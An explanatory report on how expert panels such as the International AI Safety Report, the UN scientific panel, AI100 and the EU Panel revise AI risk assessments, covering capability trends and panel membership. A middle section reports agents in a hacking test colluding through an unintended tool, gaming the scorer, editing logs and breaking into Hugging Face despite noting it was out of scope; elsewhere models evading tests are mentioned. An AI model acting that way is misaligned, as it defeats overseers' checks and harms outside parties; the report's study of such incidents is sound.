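# How Expert Panels and Multistakeholder Processes Update AI Risk Assessments, and How Such Processes Have Performed in Technology Governance

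## What is an AI risk assessment, and why does it need updating?

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be, with the evidence for it. AI companies write these assessments before they release a model, regulators ask to see them, and panels of scientists write broader ones for governments. Each assessment describes AI at a particular moment, and because the systems change quickly, somebody has to revise it. The revision matters about as much as the first version. Two ways of organising this work have a long history outside AI. Governments appointed panels of experts to report on climate change and the ozone layer, and engineers and companies drafted the internet's rules in the open.

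### The parts of an assessment

Suppose a company sells an AI agent (a program that can use software tools and carry out multi-step jobs by itself) that writes and repairs code. The same skill could help someone with little training break into a hospital's computer network and lock the patient records. That ability is the *hazard*, the thing that could cause harm. *Likelihood* is how often the harm is expected to happen over a stated period, and *severity* is how bad each case would be, measured perhaps in days without records or patient deaths.

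Suppose unskilled attackers try to break into hospitals 500 times a year. Without the agent, one attempt in 250 succeeds, which makes two break-ins. With the agent, one in 50 succeeds, which makes ten. The assessors would report that the agent adds eight break-ins a year and then estimate the harm each one causes. Only the success rate comes from testing the AI. If the agent also leads more people to try, there will be more than 500 attempts, and laboratory tests of the agent won't show that increase.

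In the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, engineers broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, use that study as an example to follow but doubt that its method carries over easily to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do that for general-purpose AI, which performs many kinds of task in settings its makers never foresaw.

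A full estimate of risk is slow to produce and open to dispute, so companies and regulators often use simpler thresholds. A *threshold* is a measured level of capability, computing power or risk at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. The company in the example might promise that once its agent succeeds half the time at a practice break-in that takes a human expert eight hours, it will sell the agent only to customers whose identity it has checked. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks containing promises of this form.

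Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend risk assessments but largely leave the method open. The AI Act's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Two honest assessors could therefore study the same agent, reach opposite conclusions about the hospital, and both comply.

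### Who makes them

An *expert panel* is a group of people appointed for their knowledge who are responsible for the content of the assessment. In a *multistakeholder process*, governments, companies, technical experts and civil society take part in drafting or deciding. In a *multilateral process*, only governments decide.

The multistakeholder idea entered diplomacy through internet governance. The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Between the meetings, the Working Group on Internet Governance was responsible for drafting a definition of internet governance and working out who should do what. The summit's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) defines internet governance as "the development and application by governments, the private sector and civil society" of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making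 procedures, and programmes" that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it.

The qualification "in their respective roles" comes between those two phrases, and the next paragraph of the Agenda defines the roles. Authority over public policy is "the sovereign right of States", companies have an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society has one "especially at community level". The Agenda recommends a "multi-stakeholder approach" as far as possible. It also says that international management of the internet should be "multilateral", and in the same sentence calls for the full involvement of companies and civil society. The delegates agreed on who should take part but left unclear who makes the final decisions. The same doubt applies to any AI process described as multistakeholder.

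Four kinds of organisation now assess AI risk or set the terms on which others do. Scientific panels summarise the evidence for governments. The Safety Report is one such summary, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) ("the UN Panel"), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly established, has written another. Regulators require assessments and may reject them. Standards bodies set out agreed methods, as they did long ago for the safety of electronic control systems. AI companies assess their own models and, according to UN News (2026), carry out many of the existing safety assessments.

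The companies have the best access to the evidence and the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. Outsiders sometimes check their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed the section on AI speeding up AI research in the AI company Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the case rested on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

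### The five steps of an update

An *update* is a published revision of a risk assessment, or of a threshold or rule based on one. It has five steps, and the hospital example can illustrate all of them.

1. Trigger. Something starts the work: a date in the calendar, an incident such as a break-in at a real hospital, or a measured result such as the agent passing a six-hour exercise.
2. Gathering of evidence. The assessors rerun the practice break-ins on the current agent, collect incident reports and ask hospitals what they have seen.
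3. Judgement. People decide what the evidence means for likelihood and severity.
4. Publication. The assessors release the new judgement, with as much of the evidence as they can or will show.
5. Use. Somebody changes what they do. The company starts its identity checks, or the hospital replaces an old server.

The second step can be quick. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 trial runs in its standard test of an agent should take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one or two weeks, because equipment breaks and human reviewers have to check whether the agent cheated. Judgement is harder to speed up. Jackson and colleagues describe one formal aid, the Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which assessors revise each probability as new test results or incidents come in. Experts still have to supply the starting probabilities, and they find it difficult to give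 well-calibrated ones.

An update can also reach a new conclusion without giving readers the evidence to check it. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI had made the company's progress, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers got the conclusion and a description of what was missing, but they could not check the reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported complaints about this even from people who shared METR's concern.

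### How fast an assessment goes stale

The UN Panel's first report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The measurements come from METR, and what one can conclude from them depends on how they work.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, several times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's *time horizon* is the human time at which this chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, and agents usually finish much faster, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In January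 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days (about six and a half months) over the whole record and every 130.8 days (just over four months) for models since 2023 (METR, 2026).

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ in *t* months. Between two reports a year apart, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/7} \approx 3.3$ if the doubling time is seven months, and $2^{12/4} = 8$ if it is four months. The table applies this to the hospital example, with an agent that starts at two hours and a threshold at eight. The two middle rows are the slower and faster trends that the UN Panel charts.

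| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon after a year | Months until the 8-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8.0 times | 16 hours | 8 |
| 4.6 months | 6.1 times | 12.2 hours | 9.2 |
| 6.6 months | 3.5 times | 7.1 hours | 13.2 |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 6.6 hours | 14 |

The agent crosses the threshold before the next annual report appears if the faster trends hold, or a month or two afterwards if the slower ones do. An assessor who publishes once a year cannot tell in advance which will happen.

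Twelve months is a fair interval for the UN Panel. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and its next annual report will feed a UN meeting in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute. The meeting is only ten months after the July report, but that report's benchmark chart stops in the spring of 2026, so its newest evidence will be about a year old by then. Bengio and colleagues provide a rough check on the arithmetic. Between their first and second reports, the tasks that agents could *reliably* complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour, a little over threefold.

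*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, allowed for uncertainty in METR's human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the hospital example, this uncertainty in the horizon matters more than the doubling time does. An agent that METR-style testing puts at two hours might really be at 4.6 hours or at 52 minutes, so it could cross the eight-hour threshold anywhere from about three months to about 22 months away.

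The tests used to measure AI capabilities also go out of date. By January 2026 few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the newest models, and in May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When few hard tasks remain, the results depend more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and barely changed those of older ones. In November METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Models progressed less on tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon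 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that real work is messier than test tasks, that agents do far worse at it, and that the gap between the charts and reality is growing. He relies on data that companies have released about their own staff, mainly from OpenAI. He finds that the length of task agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

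The OpenAI figures can also support a faster estimate of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as the slow end of the UN Panel's range. Naam is probably right about 80% success, and that rate matters to a company that wants to hand over its engineering. For the hospital, the lower success rate is the relevant one, because an attacker who fails can try again.

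### The evidence dilemma

Assessors who wait for a clear picture face a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel emphasizes the danger of waiting, because the evidence may come too late to inform the decision that needed it.

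In the first year of the hospital example, assessors have laboratory results but no victims. If the regulator orders identity checks now, it burdens honest programmers, and attackers may just move to another company's agent. If it waits for a series of real break-ins, it will have strong evidence, but about an agent several times less capable than the current ones. Some delays also can't be made up for later. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the UN Panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse after that as "almost none".

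Much of the disagreement about when to act is about which mistake is easier to undo. A regulator can drop an identity check within a month, but nobody can take back a downloaded model. This favours adopting cheap, reversible measures early. It is a much weaker reason to adopt a costly, permanent rule because of a benchmark trend, and Naam's criticism is a reminder that such trends can overstate what happens in practice.

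Thresholds partly solve this problem because they let people agree in advance on what evidence will count and what will follow from it. But they work only if the tests are reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so an agent might pass the eight-hour mark without anyone noticing. The UN Panel also points out that developers define these thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification.

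### Five tests for an assessing body

Panels, regulators, standards bodies and companies differ so much that it helps to compare them using the same tests. Five tests cover most of what a reader would want to know.

The first is speed, meaning how long the body takes to get from a trigger to a published update, compared with the pace of the thing it is assessing. For the hospital agent on the fastest trend, anything over eight months is too slow. The second is accuracy, meaning whether later events supported the judgement and whether the body was honest about its uncertainty. Accuracy is hard to score for disasters that have not happened, so often one can only check whether the body finds and corrects its own errors, as METR did in March.

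Independence concerns who appoints the assessors, who pays them and who controls their access to evidence. A conflict of interest is a tie of money, employment or loyalty that could bias an expert's judgement. In the worst case the result is capture, in which the interests a body is supposed to assess control it in practice, though not formally. Openness is separate from independence and concerns whether outsiders can see the evidence, the reasoning and the objections. It also affects legitimacy, meaning whether people who had no part in the work accept the result. METR publishes the analysis code and data for its time horizons, which allowed an outsider on a forum to find out which of its numbers were reliable.

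These tests conflict with one another. METR could study Anthropic's internal research only because Anthropic gave it access, and in exchange the company got the right to redact. An evaluator that refused such terms could have published everything it learned, but would have learned much less.

The last test, and the one that gets the least attention, is effect, or whether the assessment led anyone to act differently. The UN Panel found dozens of AI governance instruments already in use and noted that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. An update to the hospital assessment could be fast, accurate, independent and open, but patients would be in the same danger as before if the company left its sales rules alone and the hospital kept its old server.

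## How do international expert panels on AI keep their findings current?

The Safety Report and the UN Panel's long assessment each come out about once a year, with shorter documents in between. Stanford University's AI100 study reports every five years.

| Body | Publication | Date | Time since the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Interim report | May 2024 | – |
| Safety Report | First full report | 29 January 2025 | 8 months |
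| Safety Report | First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 8½ months |
| Safety Report | Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Safety Report | Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 10 weeks |
| UN Panel | Preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | – |
| UN Panel | First thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | 12 weeks |
| UN Panel | First annual report | due for May 2027 | about 8 months |
| AI100 | Third report | 10 November 2026 | 5 years |

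Diplomatic meetings explain most of these dates. The first full Safety Report came out shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second shortly before one in India. The UN Panel published its preliminary report five days before a UN conference in Geneva. Only the thematic brief responded to a single event, and it too appeared as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly.

### The Safety Report, step by step

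The Safety Report began at the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The rules of procedure, published in February 2024 in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair pick the writers and a group of senior advisers, set the scope, and make the final decision on the content, including its wording.

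Governments give input through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate and which the chair must convene at least twice for each report. The nominees tend to be scientists. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists Canada's chief science adviser and a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the panel's members. By the 2026 edition, more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominees, and that edition describes their contribution as "technical feedback only". Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but no government can remove a sentence from the Safety Report.

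More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and the writers then sent a single combined draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which make some of the models the report assesses. Bengio and colleagues took up comments "where appropriate", so reviewers could object to a passage but could not remove it.

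When the government nominees disagree, the procedures call for the chair and the secretariat to seek consensus first. If they fail, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. A single nominee's objection therefore cannot hold up publication.

Two other rules help the writers keep their findings current. First, they may not recommend policy, so they do not have to negotiate over what governments should do each time the evidence changes. In 2026 they reported that testing a model before release had become less reliable, but the rule prevents them from telling a government to require a licence. Second, they may use high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for journals. The drawback is that some of the newest evidence comes from interested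 parties. In the 2026 edition, the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks comes from the AI companies' own security analyses.

The British drafters wrote these procedures for the first two versions only and asked for a review before any later report. The arrangement still looks provisional. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term international host for it, and the 2026 edition lists staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila.

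### What changed between editions

The original plan was to publish an interim report in the second quarter of 2024 and the full report in the fourth. The interim report came out on time, and the full report was about a month late. Planning for the next edition ran from February to July 2025, which left about six months for writing and review. A report made this way contains some evidence that is already months old when it is published.

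Bengio's team introduced the Key Updates because one report a year could not keep pace with changes that take months. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. Even so, nothing appeared for eight and a half months after the first full report, and then three publications came out within 16 weeks. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by a factor of 2.3 to 4.4 in eight and a half months.

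The passages on loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system, changed considerably in a year. The January 2025 edition, as quoted by Computer Weekly, reported that some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The February 2026 edition, according to Computer Weekly, stated that AI systems were not yet capable of bringing about such a scenario and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might become so.

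The second version is better because evidence can refute it. A single bad enough incident could refute "not yet capable", and the writers would then know which sentence to change, whereas no test result can refute the observation that experts disagree.

Some differences between the editions come from changes in scope, not new evidence. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio explained that this made the report a better complement to other efforts, including the UN Panel. The decision is reasonable, but it removed the findings on bias even though nobody had withdrawn them.

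### The UN Panel's first report

A resolution created the UN Panel in August 2025, and the General Assembly appointed its members the following February. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They had 120 days to produce the July document. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes it as the "inaugural annual report", but the Panel decided that the document could not be comprehensive in that time, called it preliminary, and postponed the first annual report until 2027.

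On 19 June, the co-chairs told the General Assembly how the members had worked (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members chose seven themes and formed a working group for each. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. All 40 members met weekly, and most attended two or three meetings a week. At a retreat in Madrid in April, they set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text.

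The findings were checked extensively, but mostly by insiders. The resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, but in June Bengio was still speaking of "potentially" setting up a mechanism for doing so. The UN does not review or approve the findings, and its staff support the scientific work without directing it. An outside reader would have been more useful, because 40 people who have just spent four months agreeing on a text are not well placed to notice what they have all overlooked.

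The Panel also differs from the Safety Report in having no chair with the final say. Its preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and the Panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that forty scientists who have to agree build towards the centre, so governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The level of concern in the Panel's reports therefore rises only after most of the doubters have changed their minds, which may be some time after the evidence has changed.

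Military AI is the one subject on which the Panel cannot publish at all, because the resolution limits it to the non-military domain. The Panel has concluded that this also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that concerns the military. It would therefore have to leave new evidence about AI from a battlefield to others, even if that were the most important new evidence available.

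The preliminary report names seven areas within its remit where the Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions. One is biological misuse. Studies show that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Because the list is published, readers of the 2027 report can check which of the seven gaps the Panel has closed.

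The two bodies also have people in common. Bengio leads both, and two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, reported that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

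METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated. The agents had been taking a hacking test in which an agent proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving hidden text called a flag. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports the investigators' most surprising finding, that within hours of making contact, the agents could produce a flag for any task. Nearly all their later activity went into getting the automated scorer to accept the flags as honestly earned, including attempts to edit logs that the scorer did not read. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. One agent noted in its written reasoning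 that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The UN Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face's report. It cites the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research as evidence. The members could publish quickly largely because others had already done the forensic work. They issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones listed, so that anyone can see what changes.

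Its central argument distinguishes two ways an AI system can go wrong. A system may give a bad answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and making it more competent often helps. The harder case is misalignment, in which a capable system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Greater competence can make this worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passages in which the Panel placed the July incident in the second category. The Panel also found that several layers of protection had failed at once: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

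Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its users did not want, was able to act on that goal, and worked in a setting that did not stop it. Bengio said all three conditions had now come together in a real system. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

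The Panel declined to make recommendations, though it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might borrow. It also declined to give a probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN Panel added that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. It reported that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, that others consider them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

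That is very close to what the Safety Report said in January 2025. Twenty months of reports and one well-documented incident had given the experts a much better account of how control might be lost, but had barely changed their view of how likely the worst outcomes are. The Panel was probably right not to put a number on that likelihood. One incident proves that such a thing can happen, but estimating how often would require knowing how many comparable tests companies have run and how many other incidents they have not disclosed. As the Panel said, nobody has access to all of that information.

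Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) sharply criticized the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing its rules weakly. They also argue that the brief shifts the blame from the company to the model, in phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", and offers technical remedies where ordinary legal liability would be enough.

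The disagreement is about how much better engineering would have achieved. If proper isolation would have limited the episode to a few failed attempts, then making companies pay for poor precautions deals with most of the problem. The Panel partly concedes this, since its press release gives neglected cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, and that today's safeguards may fail once agents can plan around them. The July incident can't settle that, because the agents' conduct and the company's precautions went wrong together. But the two remedies are compatible, because a court can hold OpenAI liable whether or not anybody understands why its agents behaved as they did. The Panel is right, though, that courts would struggle with causation, the standard of reasonable care,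 and losses too large for one firm to cover.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case about language. The Panel stated that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere in the brief it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of a motive. It is better evidence for the narrower finding, quoted in Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), that agents labelled the actions unauthorised in their written reasoning and, according to the logs, carried them out anyway. With more time, an editor might have cut the claim about willingness and kept the narrower finding.

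They also ask why the Panel chose this case first. In July it had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among the subjects it planned for briefs. The list was open-ended, but the Panel covered a break-in by runaway agents before any of them. Any body that publishes in response to events will favour risks that take the form of events. Growing energy demand, or the effect of chatbots on children, may never produce a single event that prompts a brief.

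### Every five years

Experts for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) answer the same list of questions again every five years, according to its website. Stanford administers the study, and a standing committee chaired by Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, manages it. The third report came out on 10 November 2026. It has 127 pages, and a panel led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford wrote it, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

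A five-year reporting cycle is too slow to keep a safety threshold current. If the length of task that agents can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow at least 380-fold between one report and the next. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the panel's takeaways that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today.

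AI100's panel answers 12 standing questions, so it can compare its answers with those of 2021. The faster bodies lack this continuity. The Safety Report, for example, changed its scope after one edition. The AI100 panel found that military AI, which the UN Panel must leave out of its reports, had gone from hypothetical speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts.

A report produced on a slow cycle can also be current when it appears. Infobae's account of the November AI100 report includes the July break-in. The UN Panel had written in July that research did not yet allow a clear conclusion about the labour market. Four months later, the AI100 panel could cite a Stanford estimate of employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming. By June 2026, it was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Infobae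 reports this alongside an Anthropic study that found slower hiring of young people but no extra unemployment, and Danish research that found no effect on earnings or hours. AI100 is the slowest of the three bodies, and its report was the most current for at least a few weeks, but by 2030 it will be by far the most out of date.

### How much checking a fast document needs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested how the UN Panel could publish quickly and still have its work reviewed. A working group would publish a preliminary draft as soon as it had approved the text, and a final version would follow after consultation with a wider expert committee. The "advance unedited" brief resembles the first half of that plan. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, UN Secretary-General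 António Guterres backed the brief on the day it came out and encouraged experts at AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, in effect asking for outside review after publication.

When a panel publishes first and revises later, readers may never see the revision. News reports led with the Panel's statement that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and the press release did not indicate how confident the members were in that judgement. If a later version of the brief softened it, the correction would reach a small fraction of the people who saw the headline.

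It probably makes sense to publish the facts of an incident quickly and take longer over predictions. METR and the two companies could confirm or correct the number of agents involved, the layers of protection that failed and the order of events within days, and governments had good reason to want those facts before the General Assembly met. There was less reason to publish a judgement in September about whether safeguards will hold against agents that nobody has built yet, and such a judgement would benefit greatly from the kind of outside criticism that the Safety Report's drafts receive. The members did separate what the incident shows from what might happen later, so they can revise one without the other. Their 2027 annual report will be the first time they have to review one of their own briefs.

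## Who sits on an expert panel, and who checks their interests?

The UN Panel's 40 members got their seats through an open call and a vote of the General Assembly, and they must review their own brief in 2027. Governments nominated the people who advise on the Safety Report. The European Commission, the EU's executive, picked 60 experts ("the EU Panel") to help it enforce the AI Act.

| | Safety Report's advisory panel | UN Panel | EU Panel |
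|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 33 | 40 | 60 |
| Who chooses | Each government or organisation names its own | The UN Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly votes on it | The European Commission, after a public call |
| Nationality | One seat per country | At most two members per country | One to three per EU or EEA country, which together hold at least four-fifths of the seats |
| People employed by technology companies | Some | Some | None from AI providers |
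| Role | Comments on the chair's draft | Writes and agrees the text | Advises the regulator |

### Governments, an open call and a regulator

In the UK government's July 2025 list, the Safety Report's advisory panel has one seat for each of the 30 countries invited to Bletchley and one each for the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Two seats were vacant. Governments may nominate anyone, but judging by their job titles, about 19 of the 31 people named worked for a ministry, a public agency or an international organisation. The US nominee was a government lawyer at the Commerce Department, and Türkiye's was a director general for EU and foreign relations. Only six came from universities or research institutes. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony.

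Government nominees comment on the Safety Report but do not write it, so its independence depends far more on whom Bengio recruits than on whom governments send. The nominees' other job is to promote the findings at home, which a ministry official may do better than a professor.

The UN's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and, according to the United Nations, drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Under the General Assembly resolution that created the Panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Secretary-General António Guterres also had to weigh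 expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. He proposed 19 women and 21 men.

The phrase "due consideration" hides a disagreement between governments. Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have more say over nominations and some link to how the Panel is run. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel needed protection from big technology companies.

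In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes the US delegate's complaint about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. Her complaint had merit, because although the UN published its criteria, Guterres gave the Assembly 40 names for 40 seats, so delegates could not compare the candidates with those not selected. Ukraine abstained on the whole list but objected to only one name, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank who also chairs Russia's AI ethics commission. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the initiative but saw a potential conflict of interest.

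The nationality cap leaves the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, with four seats between them. A panel chosen only for technical reputation would have very different members. The cap probably helps a report get serious attention in countries that build no models, but it did not win over the United States, whose government has the most power over the companies.

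The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts on renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, should have at least one expert and at most three, provided that someone suitable applies. Applications closed in September 2025, and the European Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least one member from each of the 27 EU countries and 11 from outside the European Economic Area, one short of the maximum.

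Bengio is one of the 11, so the overlap between the Safety Report and the UN Panel extends to this third body, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs.

The EU Panel has few ties to AI companies but close ties to the Commission. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation, decides with the chair who works on which task, and staffs the secretariat, half from its AI Office and half from its research service. It pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for work they start themselves, such as warning the AI Office about a dangerous model. The AI Office also helps European AI companies find customers. Members can still criticise the Commission, but they will not be paid for doing so.

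### What company insiders know

Four members of the UN Panel have their main jobs at US technology companies, as Oweke points out. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and also a Stanford professor. Others have commercial ties outside the big American firms. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, though he now directs a Chinese research laboratory.

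The EU's rule would have excluded all four. At no time during their term may experts on the EU Panel be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule could also exclude a professor who advises an AI company for a fee.

The case for including insiders is that companies hold much of the knowledge. They run the largest models, see the failures first and publish only part of what they find. An academic who has never worked on a frontier model may not know which questions to ask. But current employees usually have a duty of confidentiality, so they can offer a panel mostly general know-how, which former employees also have. The EU's rule applies only during a member's term, so it doesn't exclude former staff. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, are on the EU Panel.

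The EU Panel can also seek company documents. If a third of its members agree, the member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to demand them. The Commission may refuse, but documents that a company must hand over are better evidence than the impressions of an employee who still works there. The best argument for the four company seats on the UN Panel is that its resolution gives it no such power, so it has to rely on what people know and what companies choose to publish.

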